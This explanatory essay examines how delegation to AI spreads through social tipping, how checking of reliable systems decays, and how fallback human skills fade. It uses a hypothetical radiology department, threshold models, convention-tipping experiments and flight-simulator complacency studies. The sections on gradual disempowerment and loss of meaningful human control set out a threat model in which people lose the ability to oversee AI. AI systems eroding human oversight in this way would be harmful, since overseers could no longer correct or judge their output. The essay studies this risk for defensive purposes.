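# Social tipping in delegation to AI and the loss of fallback human skills

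## The argument, its links and its terms

Social tipping in delegation to AI is a process in which people and organisations hand work to AI systems partly because others have done so, until the practice spreads by itself. *Delegation* means letting an AI or other automated system do a task or make a decision that would otherwise have fallen to a person. Several writers on the risks of AI connect social tipping with the decay of the human skills that delegation leaves unused. Their combined argument is about reversibility: a society could reach a point where returning to human work costs more than carrying on with AI, even if returning would be better, and where the people formally in charge can no longer tell good work from bad.

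### A department that wants to stop

Imagine a hospital radiology department that buys an AI system to read chest X-rays. The evidence for the product is respectable, but the deciding factor is that most neighbouring hospitals already have it, and the head of department does not want to explain to the board why theirs doesn't. Five years later, the supplier has more than doubled the fee and the software keeps missing things on images from a new scanner. The department would like to go back to reading its own images, but it can't do so soon or at a cost that anyone will approve.

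The trouble began when purchases by neighbouring hospitals reached the head of department's *adoption threshold*, the share of others who must already have adopted a practice before a given person adopts it. When one hospital's purchase lifts the local share past the next hospital's threshold, and that hospital's purchase does the same for another, the series of adoptions is a *social tipping cascade*. The *tipping point* is the level of adoption beyond which adoption keeps growing without any further outside push. Past it, the supplier could stop offering discounts and still gain customers. Some of this copying is a sensible response to evidence, as when a hospital buys because waiting times fell at a neighbouring one. *Conformity* is the narrower case of adopting a practice because others have, apart from any evidence that it works better.

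The radiologists then began to check the software less. In the first months they had read each image before looking at the software's answer. The answer was nearly always right, so they began to look at it first and then only briefly at the image. A very reliable system deserves less checking than a poor one, so checking less becomes *complacency* only when people check less than the error rate and the stakes call for. The mistake that tends to follow is *automation bias*, in which a radiologist accepts a wrong answer or overlooks a broken rib because the software did not flag it.

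Meanwhile, the department's skills faded. Its *fallback skill* is its ability to read X-rays acceptably when the system is unavailable or switched off, usually measured by *unaided performance*, which is how well people do the task without the tool. Two things can lower it. One is *skill loss*, as when a consultant who once read a hundred images a day becomes slower and less sure. The other is *failure to learn*, as when a trainee who arrived in the second year never learned to read X-rays alone because the software did the work that would have taught them. A refresher course can't fix failure to learn, because the trainee has no earlier skill to restore.

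The department also cut what it no longer seemed to need, and each cut was a reasonable budget decision at the time. It dropped the weekly session in which trainees read images unaided, left two posts empty when the workload fell, and did not replace the consultant who taught the subject.

So going back now means hiring, retraining and running slowly for a year or more while the neighbours carry on as before. Suppose the department bought the system when the fee fell to £5 a scan, and would give it up only if the fee passed £20. At £12, it keeps the system, while a similar department that never bought it still wouldn't. This is *bistability*, where two outcomes are stable under the same conditions and which one holds depends on history. The gap between £5 and £20 is *hysteresis*, which means that undoing a change takes a reversal well past the level that triggered it. *Modeling the Coevolution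 of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) expresses this pattern in equations. The department is in *lock-in* if it keeps the system although its reasons for buying have gone and another arrangement may be better.

The last link in the chain is the loss of *meaningful human control*, which requires that people can understand, direct and answer for what an automated system does, and not merely be present. A radiologist who cannot tell a good reading from a bad one may still sign every report, but the signature is then a formality.

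Real hospitals do withdraw such tools. One multi-site trust in Britain's National Health Service decommissioned an AI system for triaging chest X-rays, and researchers surveyed its staff two months later. Their paper, *Responsible AI Off-Boarding in Radiology* (2026), argues that the governance of AI covers buying, validating and monitoring these tools but offers little guidance on removing them when funding, contracts or strategy change abruptly. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* lists more withdrawals in the United States. These cases show that it is false to say nobody can go back. The imaginary department differs because it waited five years, long enough for staff to turn over, and delegated the reading itself. Triage software sorts images by urgency and usually leaves a person to read them, so the skill stays in use.

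A chain of six links is weaker than it seems when told as a story, because every link can be plausible while the whole chain is unlikely. If each link held with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold with probability 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. The true figure could be higher because the links are not independent (people who check less also practise less). But good evidence for one link, such as fading skill, does not strengthen a weak link elsewhere in the chain.

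### Less skilled, unable to go back, no longer in control

People who write about "deskilling" often don't distinguish between the claims that people have become less skilled, that they cannot go back, and that they have lost control. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

To show that people have lost skill, researchers have to measure their performance without the tool and compare it with their own earlier results or with those of comparable people who never used it. To show that people have failed to learn a skill, researchers have to compare trainees who learned with the tool and trainees who learned without it. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* reports a much-cited 2025 study of endoscopists who routinely used AI during colonoscopies. Their detection rate for precancerous lesions dropped from 28.4% to 22.4% when they worked without it.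 In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah discusses this result alongside a pooled analysis of 24,000 patients in which AI assistance raised detection by roughly 20 percent. Doctors can therefore get worse at working alone even while they find more cancers with AI. Whether this does more harm than good depends on how often the AI is unavailable and what happens when it is.

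To show that people cannot go back, an observer would need to find adopters who keep the system after their reasons for adopting it have gone, while similar non-adopters, offered the same product at the same price, decline it. The observer would then have to trace the difference to lost skill and training, because long contracts and awkward software also make leaving difficult, even for a radiologist who can still read X-rays unaided. If the AI is still better, people who stay with it are doing so by choice.

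Average skill is a poor guide to whether a population can return to working without AI. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models a population whose members imitate more successful peers. Adopting AI takes them no effort, but returning means rebuilding lost skill, which gets harder the longer they have used AI. The ability to return should then depend on the skill of non-users and recent adopters, who have to perform well enough without AI for others to copy them. The model assumes identical people who mix freely, and nobody has calibrated it against data, so it can't be used to estimate how close any profession is to lock-in. It does suggest counting the radiologists within reach who still read scans well without AI and could teach. Lock-in also doesn't require conformity, since people in the model adopt AI by copying success.

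Measuring loss of control requires testing the supervisors. A hospital could insert known errors into the software's output and check whether the person signing off notices them, has the time and authority to overrule the system, and changes what happens to the patient by doing so. A low rate of overruling is not enough to show whether control has been lost, because the system may be excellent or the reviewer may be inattentive. Control also depends on more than skill, since even excellent radiologists lose it if management allows them only four seconds per image. Whether a supervisor needs the underlying skill at all is disputed.

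### Where the argument comes from

E. M. Forster told an early version of the argument in "The Machine Stops", a short story published in *The Oxford and Cambridge Review* in November 1909. He meant it as a rebuttal to one of the "earlier heavens" of H. G. Wells. Most of humanity lives underground in single rooms, and a global Machine supplies air, food, medicine and conversation. The story already contains several links in the modern argument. The authorities abolish the respirators that people need to visit the surface, and most people welcome this because they distrust first-hand experience. Those who refuse to worship the Machine risk expulsion. People put up with faults when they first appear, and when the faults become serious, nobody remembers how to repair them. The Machine collapses and its dependents die. The species survives only because some people had been living on the surface,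 outside the system, with their skills intact. The story shows that such a sequence is coherent, but it isn't evidence that the sequence is likely.

The modern academic version is the gradual disempowerment thesis, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, contrast with the more familiar scenario of a sudden AI takeover. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well because people steer them explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people, which implicitly keeps the systems in line. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers, for example, cannot ignore them entirely. AI that replaces human labour and thought weakens both kinds of influence. Trouble in one system then spreads to the next, as when companies use profits from AI to shape policy and public opinion. People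 end up "disempowered", meaning "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This can happen without any AI seeking power, because firms and states that keep humans involved lose to those that don't.

Loss of skill plays a small part in gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop developing abilities that they expect AI to take over, as when a medical student avoids radiology for that reason. But their main mechanism would work even if nobody had lost any skills, because a highly skilled worker still loses influence when nobody needs their work. Gradual disempowerment could therefore happen without skills fading. A profession could also become locked into delegating to AI without any general disempowerment.

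*When Autonomy Breaks* (Joshua Krook, 2025) places more emphasis on skill. Krook starts from four assumptions: that people are autonomous and no reward can compensate for losing this; that AI will become smarter than humans at a wide range of tasks; that people will hand over decisions until deciding for themselves becomes illogical; and that institutions will then come to resist human decision-making. Krook argues that de-skilling follows, affecting critical thinking, decision-making and even social care. Krook also uses the term "tipping point", for the stage at which relying on human judgement no longer makes sense because AI does better. This differs from the sense used above because it depends on performance, regardless of the number of adopters.

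Krook also differs from Kulveit and colleagues in supposing that the AI acts in humanity's best interests. Krook compares this situation to conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over someone's affairs, and uses Britney Spears, who spent thirteen years under one, as the main example. For Krook, the harm is the loss of freedom, however good the guardian's decisions are. But the example fits the rest of the argument poorly, because Spears kept touring and performing throughout and so lost control without losing her skills. The conservatorship also ended, after a public campaign by fans, whereas Krook predicts a "slow and irrevocable decline" for humanity.

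Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out responses like that campaign. In these accounts, including Krook's, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and feedback only makes things worse. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight about it, so that trends may branch or reverse. The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that pressure from the other systems would wear down resistance in any one of them. Still, some corrective feedback is already visible in medicine. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are putting safeguards in place to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement.

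### Long division, farming and what might be different

Most people in rich countries cannot farm, and few adults could do long division quickly on paper, but hardly anyone regards this as a loss of control. Appiah argues that people have always moved skill out of their heads and into tools and institutions, and that "most forms of de-skilling, if you take the long view, are benign." Nobody knows how to make a pencil from scratch, because that takes the skills of foresters, miners, chemists and others, yet there is no shortage of pencils. On this view, reserve skills matter, but they only have to exist somewhere in the system. Appiah makes two exceptions. One is the steady decay of basic abilities with no compensating gain, which can leave a system without reserves when something fails. The other is the erosion of judgement, imagination and empathy, which Appiah regards as part of being human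 rather than as backups.

The farming comparison is reassuring because farmers still exist, and a customer who cannot grow wheat can tell whether bread is edible and can buy it from another baker. Anyone who thinks AI is different has to explain which of these protections it removes.

One possible difference between AI and earlier automation is breadth. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a calculator took over arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate, whereas AI can increasingly do both. Earlier automation pushed workers towards more complex tasks. If AI performs those too, the number of people with the skills to take over from it may fall in many fields at once. How far it falls will depend on what AI becomes able to do and how employers use it, so existing cases of de-skilling can't settle the question.

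Judgement is another skill that people may delegate to AI. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, notes that CT and MRI gave radiologists more to see but left the interpretation to them, whereas AI has begun to interpret. Wu accepts delegating repetitive work, provided that whoever delegates a task understands it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong. Patients can't judge an X-ray report the way customers judge bread, so they lose their protection against errors if the radiologist can't judge it either.

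The evidence for the remaining worry, that a few suppliers will serve everyone, is thin. Ridley, in *Major shake-up looms for AI platform sector*, reports that Bayer is closing its radiology AI platform business, including its subsidiary Blackford Analysis, five years after entering the field. Hospitals that reached their AI tools through those platforms must now make other arrangements. This shows that hospitals depend on their suppliers, but not that there are few suppliers. A hospital can replace one vendor fairly easily if ten others sell a comparable product, but much less easily if all ten use the same underlying model.

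## How the choice to delegate spreads from person to person

The imaginary radiology department bought its software mainly because its neighbours had. If much delegation happens this way, AI could spread further than its merits justify, and a small change at the right moment could determine whether a whole profession adopts it. Sociologists developed mathematical models of this kind of copying decades before AI systems were on sale.

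### Thresholds and tipping points

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) uses the example of a crowd deciding whether to riot. The same reasoning applies to 100 office workers deciding whether to let AI write their reports. Each has an adoption threshold, counted here as the number of colleagues who must already be using the AI before that worker will. Suppose one worker has a threshold of 0, another 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The worker with threshold 0 starts unprompted, which is enough for the worker with threshold 1 to start. Those two users are enough for the worker with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 use it.

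If the worker whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first worker still starts, but everybody else waits for a second user and adoption stops at one person. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. A visitor would probably call the first office keen on AI and the second sceptical, although the two differ by one person. Granovetter made the same point about riots, warning that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what the group does.

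If x(t) is the share of people using AI at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is at or below x, then x(t+1) = F(x(t)). In the first office, F(0) is 0.01, F(0.01) is 0.02 and so on up to 1. In the second, F(0) and F(0.01) are both 0.01, so adoption stops at 1%.

Plotting F(x) together with the diagonal line y = x shows where the tipping points are. Where the curve lies above the diagonal, more people are willing to use AI than currently do, so adoption grows. Where it lies below, adoption shrinks, provided people can stop using AI. Adoption settles where the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below. A crossing from below to above is a tipping point, because adoption moves away from it in both directions.

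Suppose the thresholds of the 100 workers follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 10. The cumulative curve then crosses the diagonal at about 1%, 14% and almost 100%. Left alone, the office settles at about one user. If the supplier gives free trials to 13 workers, only 11 or 12 people have thresholds that low, so use falls back towards one. If it gives trials to 15, the number of users rises from 15 to 16, 18, 24, 48 and then 99.

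The spread of thresholds matters as well as the average. When Granovetter kept the average at 25 and gradually increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2. A more varied group contains more people willing to go early, and they can set off the rest. If many groups of 100 are drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, about half will end with one rioter or none, because by chance they lack anyone with a threshold of 0 or anyone with a threshold of 1. Two firms that recruit the same kinds of people and buy the same AI product could therefore end up with nearly everyone delegating at one and almost no one at the other.

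Real offices are probably more predictable than this. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let simulated people occasionally act against their own thresholds. At one noise level, people did so about 3% of the time on average. Much of the unpredictability disappeared, because somebody would join on a whim and fill the gap in thresholds that had kept others from joining. Whims could also start a cascade in a group where nobody had a threshold of 0. People do try software out of boredom or curiosity, so whether delegation spreads through an office should seldom depend on one worker's threshold, although tipping points still exist.

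### Four reasons to follow other people

Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the point at which the perceived benefits of joining exceed the perceived costs. Other people's choices can change those benefits and costs through learning, conformity, competition or orders from an employer. These can all produce the same adoption data, so a threshold describes when someone adopts but doesn't explain why.

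Learning from other people's choices can go wrong even when everyone reasons well. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, described how people who decide in sequence can start an *informational cascade*, which begins when someone does best by copying earlier choices whatever their own information suggests. For example, doctors might decide one after another whether to use an AI note-taker. Each forms a private impression, which is right two times out of three, and can see what earlier doctors chose but not what they thought. If the first two adopt, the third should adopt even after a bad impression, because two good impressions outweigh one bad one. The third doctor's choice then reveals nothing new, so every later doctor is in the same position.

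If doctors with evenly balanced evidence follow their own impression, considering them in pairs gives the chance of a mistaken cascade. Both members of a pair are right with probability 4/9 and both are wrong with probability 1/9. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The first pair to agree determines what everyone after them chooses, so the line settles on the wrong choice one time in five. A hundred doctors who pooled their impressions would almost never choose wrongly.

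Such a cascade is also fragile, because a hundred adopters provide no more evidence than the first two. One unfavourable public report, even if no more reliable than a single doctor's impression, would make the next doctor's own impression count again. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this fragility to explain why mass behaviour can change suddenly. They also called the result conformity, but it falls outside the narrower meaning used here because each doctor is acting on evidence.

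A doctor who conforms in that narrower sense might adopt the note-taker because colleagues have started to joke about people who still type, or because being the last to use it would be embarrassing.

Competition spreads delegation through rivals' results. If a translation agency's rivals use AI to halve their prices, the agency has to match them or lose clients, even if its owner thinks the AI translations are worse and doesn't care what anyone else in the trade thinks. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, this pressure drives gradual disempowerment.

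When a manager orders staff to use AI, adoption depends on the manager's threshold rather than each worker's. If a bank tells 1,000 staff to draft half of their customer emails with AI, use jumps without any of them copying a colleague. Any cascade would run between employers, and the manager who set the target may have been learning from other firms, conforming to them or competing with them.

Coordination would weaken some of these forces more than others. Competition would weaken if rivals could make a binding agreement to limit their use of AI, since each uses it only because the others do, but competition law might forbid such an agreement. Conformity would weaken if people who privately wanted to stop discovered that most of their colleagues wanted to stop too. Staff could resist orders to use AI by bargaining together, though an employer under pressure from rivals would be less able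 to concede. Learning might not weaken, because if people pooled what they knew and the AI turned out to be good, more of them would use it.

A student who uses AI because classmates do may have seen those classmates' marks improve, may dislike being the odd one out, or may have a teacher who grades on a curve. The student could truthfully say "Everyone in my class uses it" in all three cases. But to reduce AI use, a college would have to publish evidence about learning in the first case, reveal what students privately prefer in the second, and change the grading in the third.

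### Tipping groups in experiments

Experiments have shown that groups can tip, and that the tipping point can sometimes be predicted. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both people typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Participants didn't know the size of their group and saw only their own and their partner's choices. Every group soon settled on one name.

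The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the group, and an average of only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. In each of the other five, confederates made up between 25% and 31% of the group, and most ordinary participants switched. The largest minority to fail was 21% and the smallest to succeed was 25%. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

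Centola and colleagues warned that 25% is not a universal figure, so AI will not necessarily take over a profession when a quarter of its members use it. In their model, the critical size of the committed minority depends on how many past encounters people take into account, and participants' choices fitted a memory of about 12. The confederates also never gave up, whereas ordinary early adopters can lose interest. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated committed minorities that moved around a network, and in many set-ups the new convention always won eventually. A minority that fails during an experiment might therefore succeed over several years.

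*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) is closer to this argument because it studied how a group leaves a practice that no longer suits it. The experiment divided 1,020 students into 54 "societies", mostly of 20 people. In each round, students met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then, one by one, students began to earn more from green, until everyone would have been better off if the whole society had switched. But partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger for whoever had picked the rarer colour, so the first people to leave blue paid the most.

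The researchers calculated the tipping point as 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p, where b is the extra benefit of choosing green and p is the maximum penalty for a mismatch. The formula follows if the penalty is proportional to the share of people who chose the other color. When a share f chooses green, a green chooser meets a blue partner with probability 1 − f and then loses p(1 − f), while a blue chooser meets a green partner with probability f and then loses pf. The expected penalty is therefore p(1 − f)² for green and pf² for blue, a difference of p(1 − 2f). Setting this difference equal to b gives the formula. The tipping point is 43% when b is 14% of p, and 30% when b is 40% of p.

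People differ in how much they expect their own example to speed up the change, so some will move before the tipping point. The model's prediction was that enough of them would do so if the tipping point was below about 35%, and too few if it was higher. Each condition had six societies:

| Condition | Tipping point | Societies that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
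| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Instant feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Groups of 10 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early leaders of a successful change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Public information about typical preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four conditions. When students could set the penalty themselves, they raised it over time, apparently to avoid the costs of the transition, and this kept them from switching. The poll is the best evidence that coordination can weaken conformity, because it showed students that most of the others also wanted to switch without changing the payments. Instant feedback had a much smaller effect, probably because early on it mainly showed that everybody was still choosing blue.

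Identity can stop this process. For *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (2022), Ehret, Constantino and colleagues ran a similar matching game around the 2020 US presidential election, in groups that were entirely Democrat or entirely Republican. Some groups chose between the symbols @ and #, and others between pictures of a triumphant Biden and a triumphant Trump. The pictures had no effect on the payments. Once a group had settled on an option, the researchers changed some members' payments to favour the other one. *Group identities make social tipping unreliable*, the team's plain-language account, reports that there were 68 groups and that half the members of each got new payments.

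With neutral symbols, the change spread well beyond the people with new payments, with an average spillover of 69% of the maximum possible. With the political pictures, the researchers found no detectable spillover. Groups stayed divided and lost money on mismatches, even though each contained supporters of only one party. The pictures on the buttons were enough to prevent a switch that would have earned some members more money without making anyone worse off.

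### How far the games resemble decisions about AI

A name for a face is useful only if other people use it too, but AI can help a translator even if no one else uses it. This difference matters greatly for tipping. Efferson (2021), in *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*, a commentary on the Andreoni experiment, points out that names and driving sides are special cases because everyone wants only to match other people, everyone cares about this in the same way, and those preferences don't change. These conditions allowed Sweden to move its traffic from the left to the right in ten minutes one morning in 1967.

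Most decisions about AI don't depend only on what other people do. Some people would use it if nobody else did, and some would refuse if everybody did. If 40 of 100 workers have a threshold of 0, meaning they would adopt AI even if nobody else had, and the other 60 will never adopt it, use settles at 40 and there is no tipping point. Efferson expects something like this where a population has split into groups with opposed identities. If refusing AI became a mark of pride among illustrators, for instance, more AI use elsewhere might make them more determined to refuse.

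The Andreoni game is a closer analogy because its players have their own reasons to prefer one option, those reasons change over time, and anyone who switches alone is penalized. An office where everyone expects AI-speed replies could work the same way, since anyone who stopped using AI would be penalized by falling behind on replies. But the experimenters built the penalty into the game, so their results show how people act under pressure to match others, not how much of that pressure exists in a real hospital or law firm.

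The games also differ from workplaces because a player always learns what their partner chose, while an employee can use a chatbot without telling anyone. Whether people reach their threshold for adopting depends on how much adoption they see, so hidden use could slow a cascade and loud marketing could speed it up. The games leave out skill, too. A radiologist who delegates may get worse at reading scans, but a player can still choose blue just as well after fifty rounds of green, so later models combine adoption with skill.

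### When AI agents do the choosing

People may also delegate the decision about what to adopt. A firm could ask an AI agent to compare suppliers, and how the agent responds to popularity would then help determine what spreads. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (Feng, Hitz and colleagues, 2025) compared the adoption thresholds of AI models with those of people.

The human data came from an earlier survey in which 277 people chose between energy policies and 284 chose between messaging apps. Each option listed several features and the share of peers who supported the policy or friends who used the app. Participants could also reject every option. The researchers gave AI models each participant's age, gender, education and income, plus their politics for the energy choices, and told the models to choose as that person.

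They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Claude Haiku 4.5. All five had lower average thresholds than people did, for both policies and apps. The models also generally put more weight on popularity than people did. In the energy survey, popularity accounted for 13% of the total importance people gave to the features, compared with 24% for DeepSeek, about 30% for Claude, 32% for Gemini and 51% for GPT-3.5. GPT-5 mini was the exception at 12%, but its threshold was still lower than the human one.

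Feng and colleagues calculated each threshold by subtracting the value of the new option's features from the value of the status quo, then dividing by the weight the chooser puts on popularity. If a new app falls short of the current one by 2 points and the weight is 4, the threshold is 2/4, or 50%. Either doubling the weight to 8 or improving the new app by 1 point lowers the threshold to 25%. A low threshold may therefore mean that someone is easily swayed by popularity, or only that the product is nearly good enough to choose even if no one else has.

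The researchers then simulated adoption on friendship networks from American schools, starting with 1% of the members as adopters. Replacing 20% of the people with GPT-3.5 agents multiplied average support for an energy policy by 1.14 and the number of people switching to a new app by 2.22. The agents adopted early, which gave their human neighbours more adopters to follow.

If agents that buy software behave like this, delegating one decision to them could speed up the delegation of other decisions, but this is a large extrapolation. The models were impersonating survey participants and choosing between imaginary products, while a purchasing agent might have instructions to ignore popularity and minimise cost. None of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026, and the simulation assumes that people give an AI's choice as much weight as a friend's. The human results also don't fit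 a simple cascade well, because many people's thresholds were close to 0% or 100%, so popularity had little influence on whether they adopted.

### How many people use AI, and why

Many employees in the United States use AI at work, but far fewer use it often. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% said they used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that a quarter of businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, based on a Census Bureau survey. Gallup's figures are shares of employees, while the Census Bureau's are shares of businesses, with each business counted once regardless of size.

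The 16% matters more than the 53% for an argument about fading skills, because someone who asks a chatbot for help three times a year is still doing the job themselves. Even daily users may only be tidying up emails, which leaves the main skills of most professions in regular practice.

We can't tell from these figures why people started using AI. Use may be high among computing firms because they copy each other, or because AI is more useful for writing code than for work such as baking. The gradual rise in use at work is weak evidence against a single nationwide cascade. There could still be cascades within particular trades, because an average over many trades that tip at different times can rise smoothly.

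An S-shaped adoption curve, with slow growth followed by fast growth and then a plateau, does not prove that the choice spread from person to person either. The office with 15 free trials produced one, but falling prices can also produce one without any influence between people. Suppose the most that firms will pay for a tool follows a bell curve with an average of £50 and a standard deviation of £10. If the price falls by £10 a year from £70 to £30, the share of firms buying rises from 2% to 16%, 50%, 84% and then 98%. Steady improvements in the tool would have much the same effect.

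Colleagues who adopt AI within weeks of each other may have copied one another, but they may also have similar jobs, similar tastes and the same sales representative. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart from a map of who knows whom alone. They need to change what some people see of others' adoption while keeping everything else the same.

A hospital group could measure conformity by offering an AI note-taker to 2,000 doctors on identical terms. All of them would get the same detailed trial results, so other doctors' choices would add little evidence about the tool's quality. A random half would also read that 70% of doctors at one distant hospital use it, and the rest would read that 20% do at another. Both figures would be true. Neither hospital would compete with the doctors' own, and managers would not require the tool or see who used it. Any difference in uptake between the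 two halves would then be mostly due to conformity. The group could also make the choices of some randomly selected doctors visible to their colleagues, to measure how much of the conformity comes from fear of what other people think.

The survey data that Feng and colleagues used had part of this design, because the stated popularity of each option varied separately from its other features. But people may reasonably treat popularity as a sign of quality, and a messaging app is more useful when friends have it, so the survey can't separate conformity from learning or convenience. It also didn't offer anyone an AI tool. The matching games isolate social pressure better, but their players chose names, colours and pictures. These results therefore can't be used to estimate how much conformity affects delegation to AI.

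A year later, the hospital group could run the test in reverse by telling a random half of the users that doctors elsewhere had begun to stop, if that was true. Granovetter noted that cascades can run backwards, with each person who leaves making it easier for the next to leave. If conformity keeps doctors using the note-taker, some of those told should stop too. If they want to stop but can no longer write good notes unaided, news about other hospitals won't help, because the obstacle is lost skill.

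## Why people stop checking a system that usually works

People who delegate to AI can catch its mistakes and get some practice at the task by checking its work carefully. But in experiments on earlier automation, people often missed errors when the system was usually right, and some of the reasons apply to AI too.

### The jobs that automation leaves to people

Engineers often automate a process because they regard its human operators as slow and unreliable. Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that in chemical plants and power stations, this left the operators with the tasks the engineers couldn't automate. Usually that meant watching the machinery and taking over when it went wrong.

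Citing earlier experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

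Checking is even harder when the system makes decisions, and Bainbridge called it an impossible task. A computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator can't follow each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. It is also strange to rely on human judgement to catch the computer's mistakes if the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

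Taking over is hard because an emergency calls for unusual actions and more skill than normal running, yet the operator has had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand. The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get that feel, but nobody can do this before an unexpected failure. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

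The half-hour limit applies to watching a motionless dial, so it doesn't transfer directly to a lawyer reading an AI's draft contract. But the lawyer still has to judge a system that outperforms them, and this gets harder as AI improves.

### What a check is worth

A check is worth making if p × H × d > c, where p is the chance that the output is wrong, H is the harm an uncaught error would do, d is the chance that the check would catch it, and c is the cost of checking.

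Suppose a doctor uses AI to write up consultations. One note in 100 contains a serious error, a careful read catches half of these errors, and each read takes £2 of the doctor's time. Checking is worthwhile if an error would do more than £400 of harm, since 0.01 × 0.5 × £400 = £2. If a new version of the AI makes a serious error in only one note in 1,000, this threshold rises to £4,000. For errors that do £1,000 of harm, the value of a check falls from £5 to 50p, which is less than the £2 it costs, so the doctor can reasonably stop reading the notes.

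The value of d can change too. If the doctor gets out of practice and catches only one error in ten, the harm needed to justify a check rises again, to £20,000, even if the AI gets no better.

In practice, the doctor doesn't know p and has to estimate it from the errors they learn about. Suppose the AI is wrong once in 100 notes, but the doctor reads only one note in 20 and catches half of the errors in those. The doctor will notice about one error in every 4,000 notes. Unless patients or colleagues report the rest, the AI will seem 40 times more reliable than it is, and reading even fewer notes will seem reasonable.

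People may also misjudge what they gain by using AI. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, gave American adults small tasks, such as summarising an article, to do either alone or with GPT-4o. A separate group, who only predicted how long the tasks would take, expected AI to save more than a minute on average. Overall it saved no time, though it sped up the harder tasks by about 26 seconds. People still found the work less effortful with AI. On one logic problem, they spent almost two minutes longer digesting the AI's answer than writing the prompt. If people use AI mainly to spare themselves effort, a careful check removes much of that benefit, and it may feel like more of a burden than the time it takes would suggest.

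A further problem arises when many people use the same system. Suppose 500 medical practices use one AI product to sort incoming letters by urgency, and each practice receives 2,000 letters a year. A single fault makes the AI wrongly file one letter in 10,000 as routine, and each mistake does £4,000 of harm. Checking a letter costs £2 and would catch half of these mistakes, so each check saves the practice only 20p on average. No practice therefore checks, and the fault causes about 100 mistakes a year across all the practices, at a total cost of £400,000.

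If every practice checked 100 letters a year, each would spend £200, and there would be a 92% chance that at least one of them caught a mistake within the year. The supplier could then fix the fault for everybody, saving each practice an average of £800 a year. But a practice that checked alone would spend £200 to prevent about £20 of harm directly. Each practice is therefore right to stop checking if the others have stopped, even though all of them would be better off if they all continued. This assumes that someone reports the mistake and the supplier fixes the fault. The result would change if the practices used different products, because a fault in one product would affect fewer letters and finding it would benefit fewer practices.

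### Missed failures in the flight simulator

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they described as the first empirical evidence that automation-induced complacency affects performance. Participants in a simple flight simulation had to keep a marker on target, manage fuel, and monitor an automated system meant to detect engine faults, all at the same time. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability caught about 33% of the automation's failures, while those with variable reliability caught about 82%.

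When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. When they had two other tasks as well, they turned their attention to those, especially when the automation behaved consistently.

Checking a reliable system less often might be sensible. Human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missed failures alone can't prove complacency. A person monitoring three displays could check each one as often as they should and still miss a failure because they were looking at another display. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often an ideal operator would look, and then show that real operators look less often.

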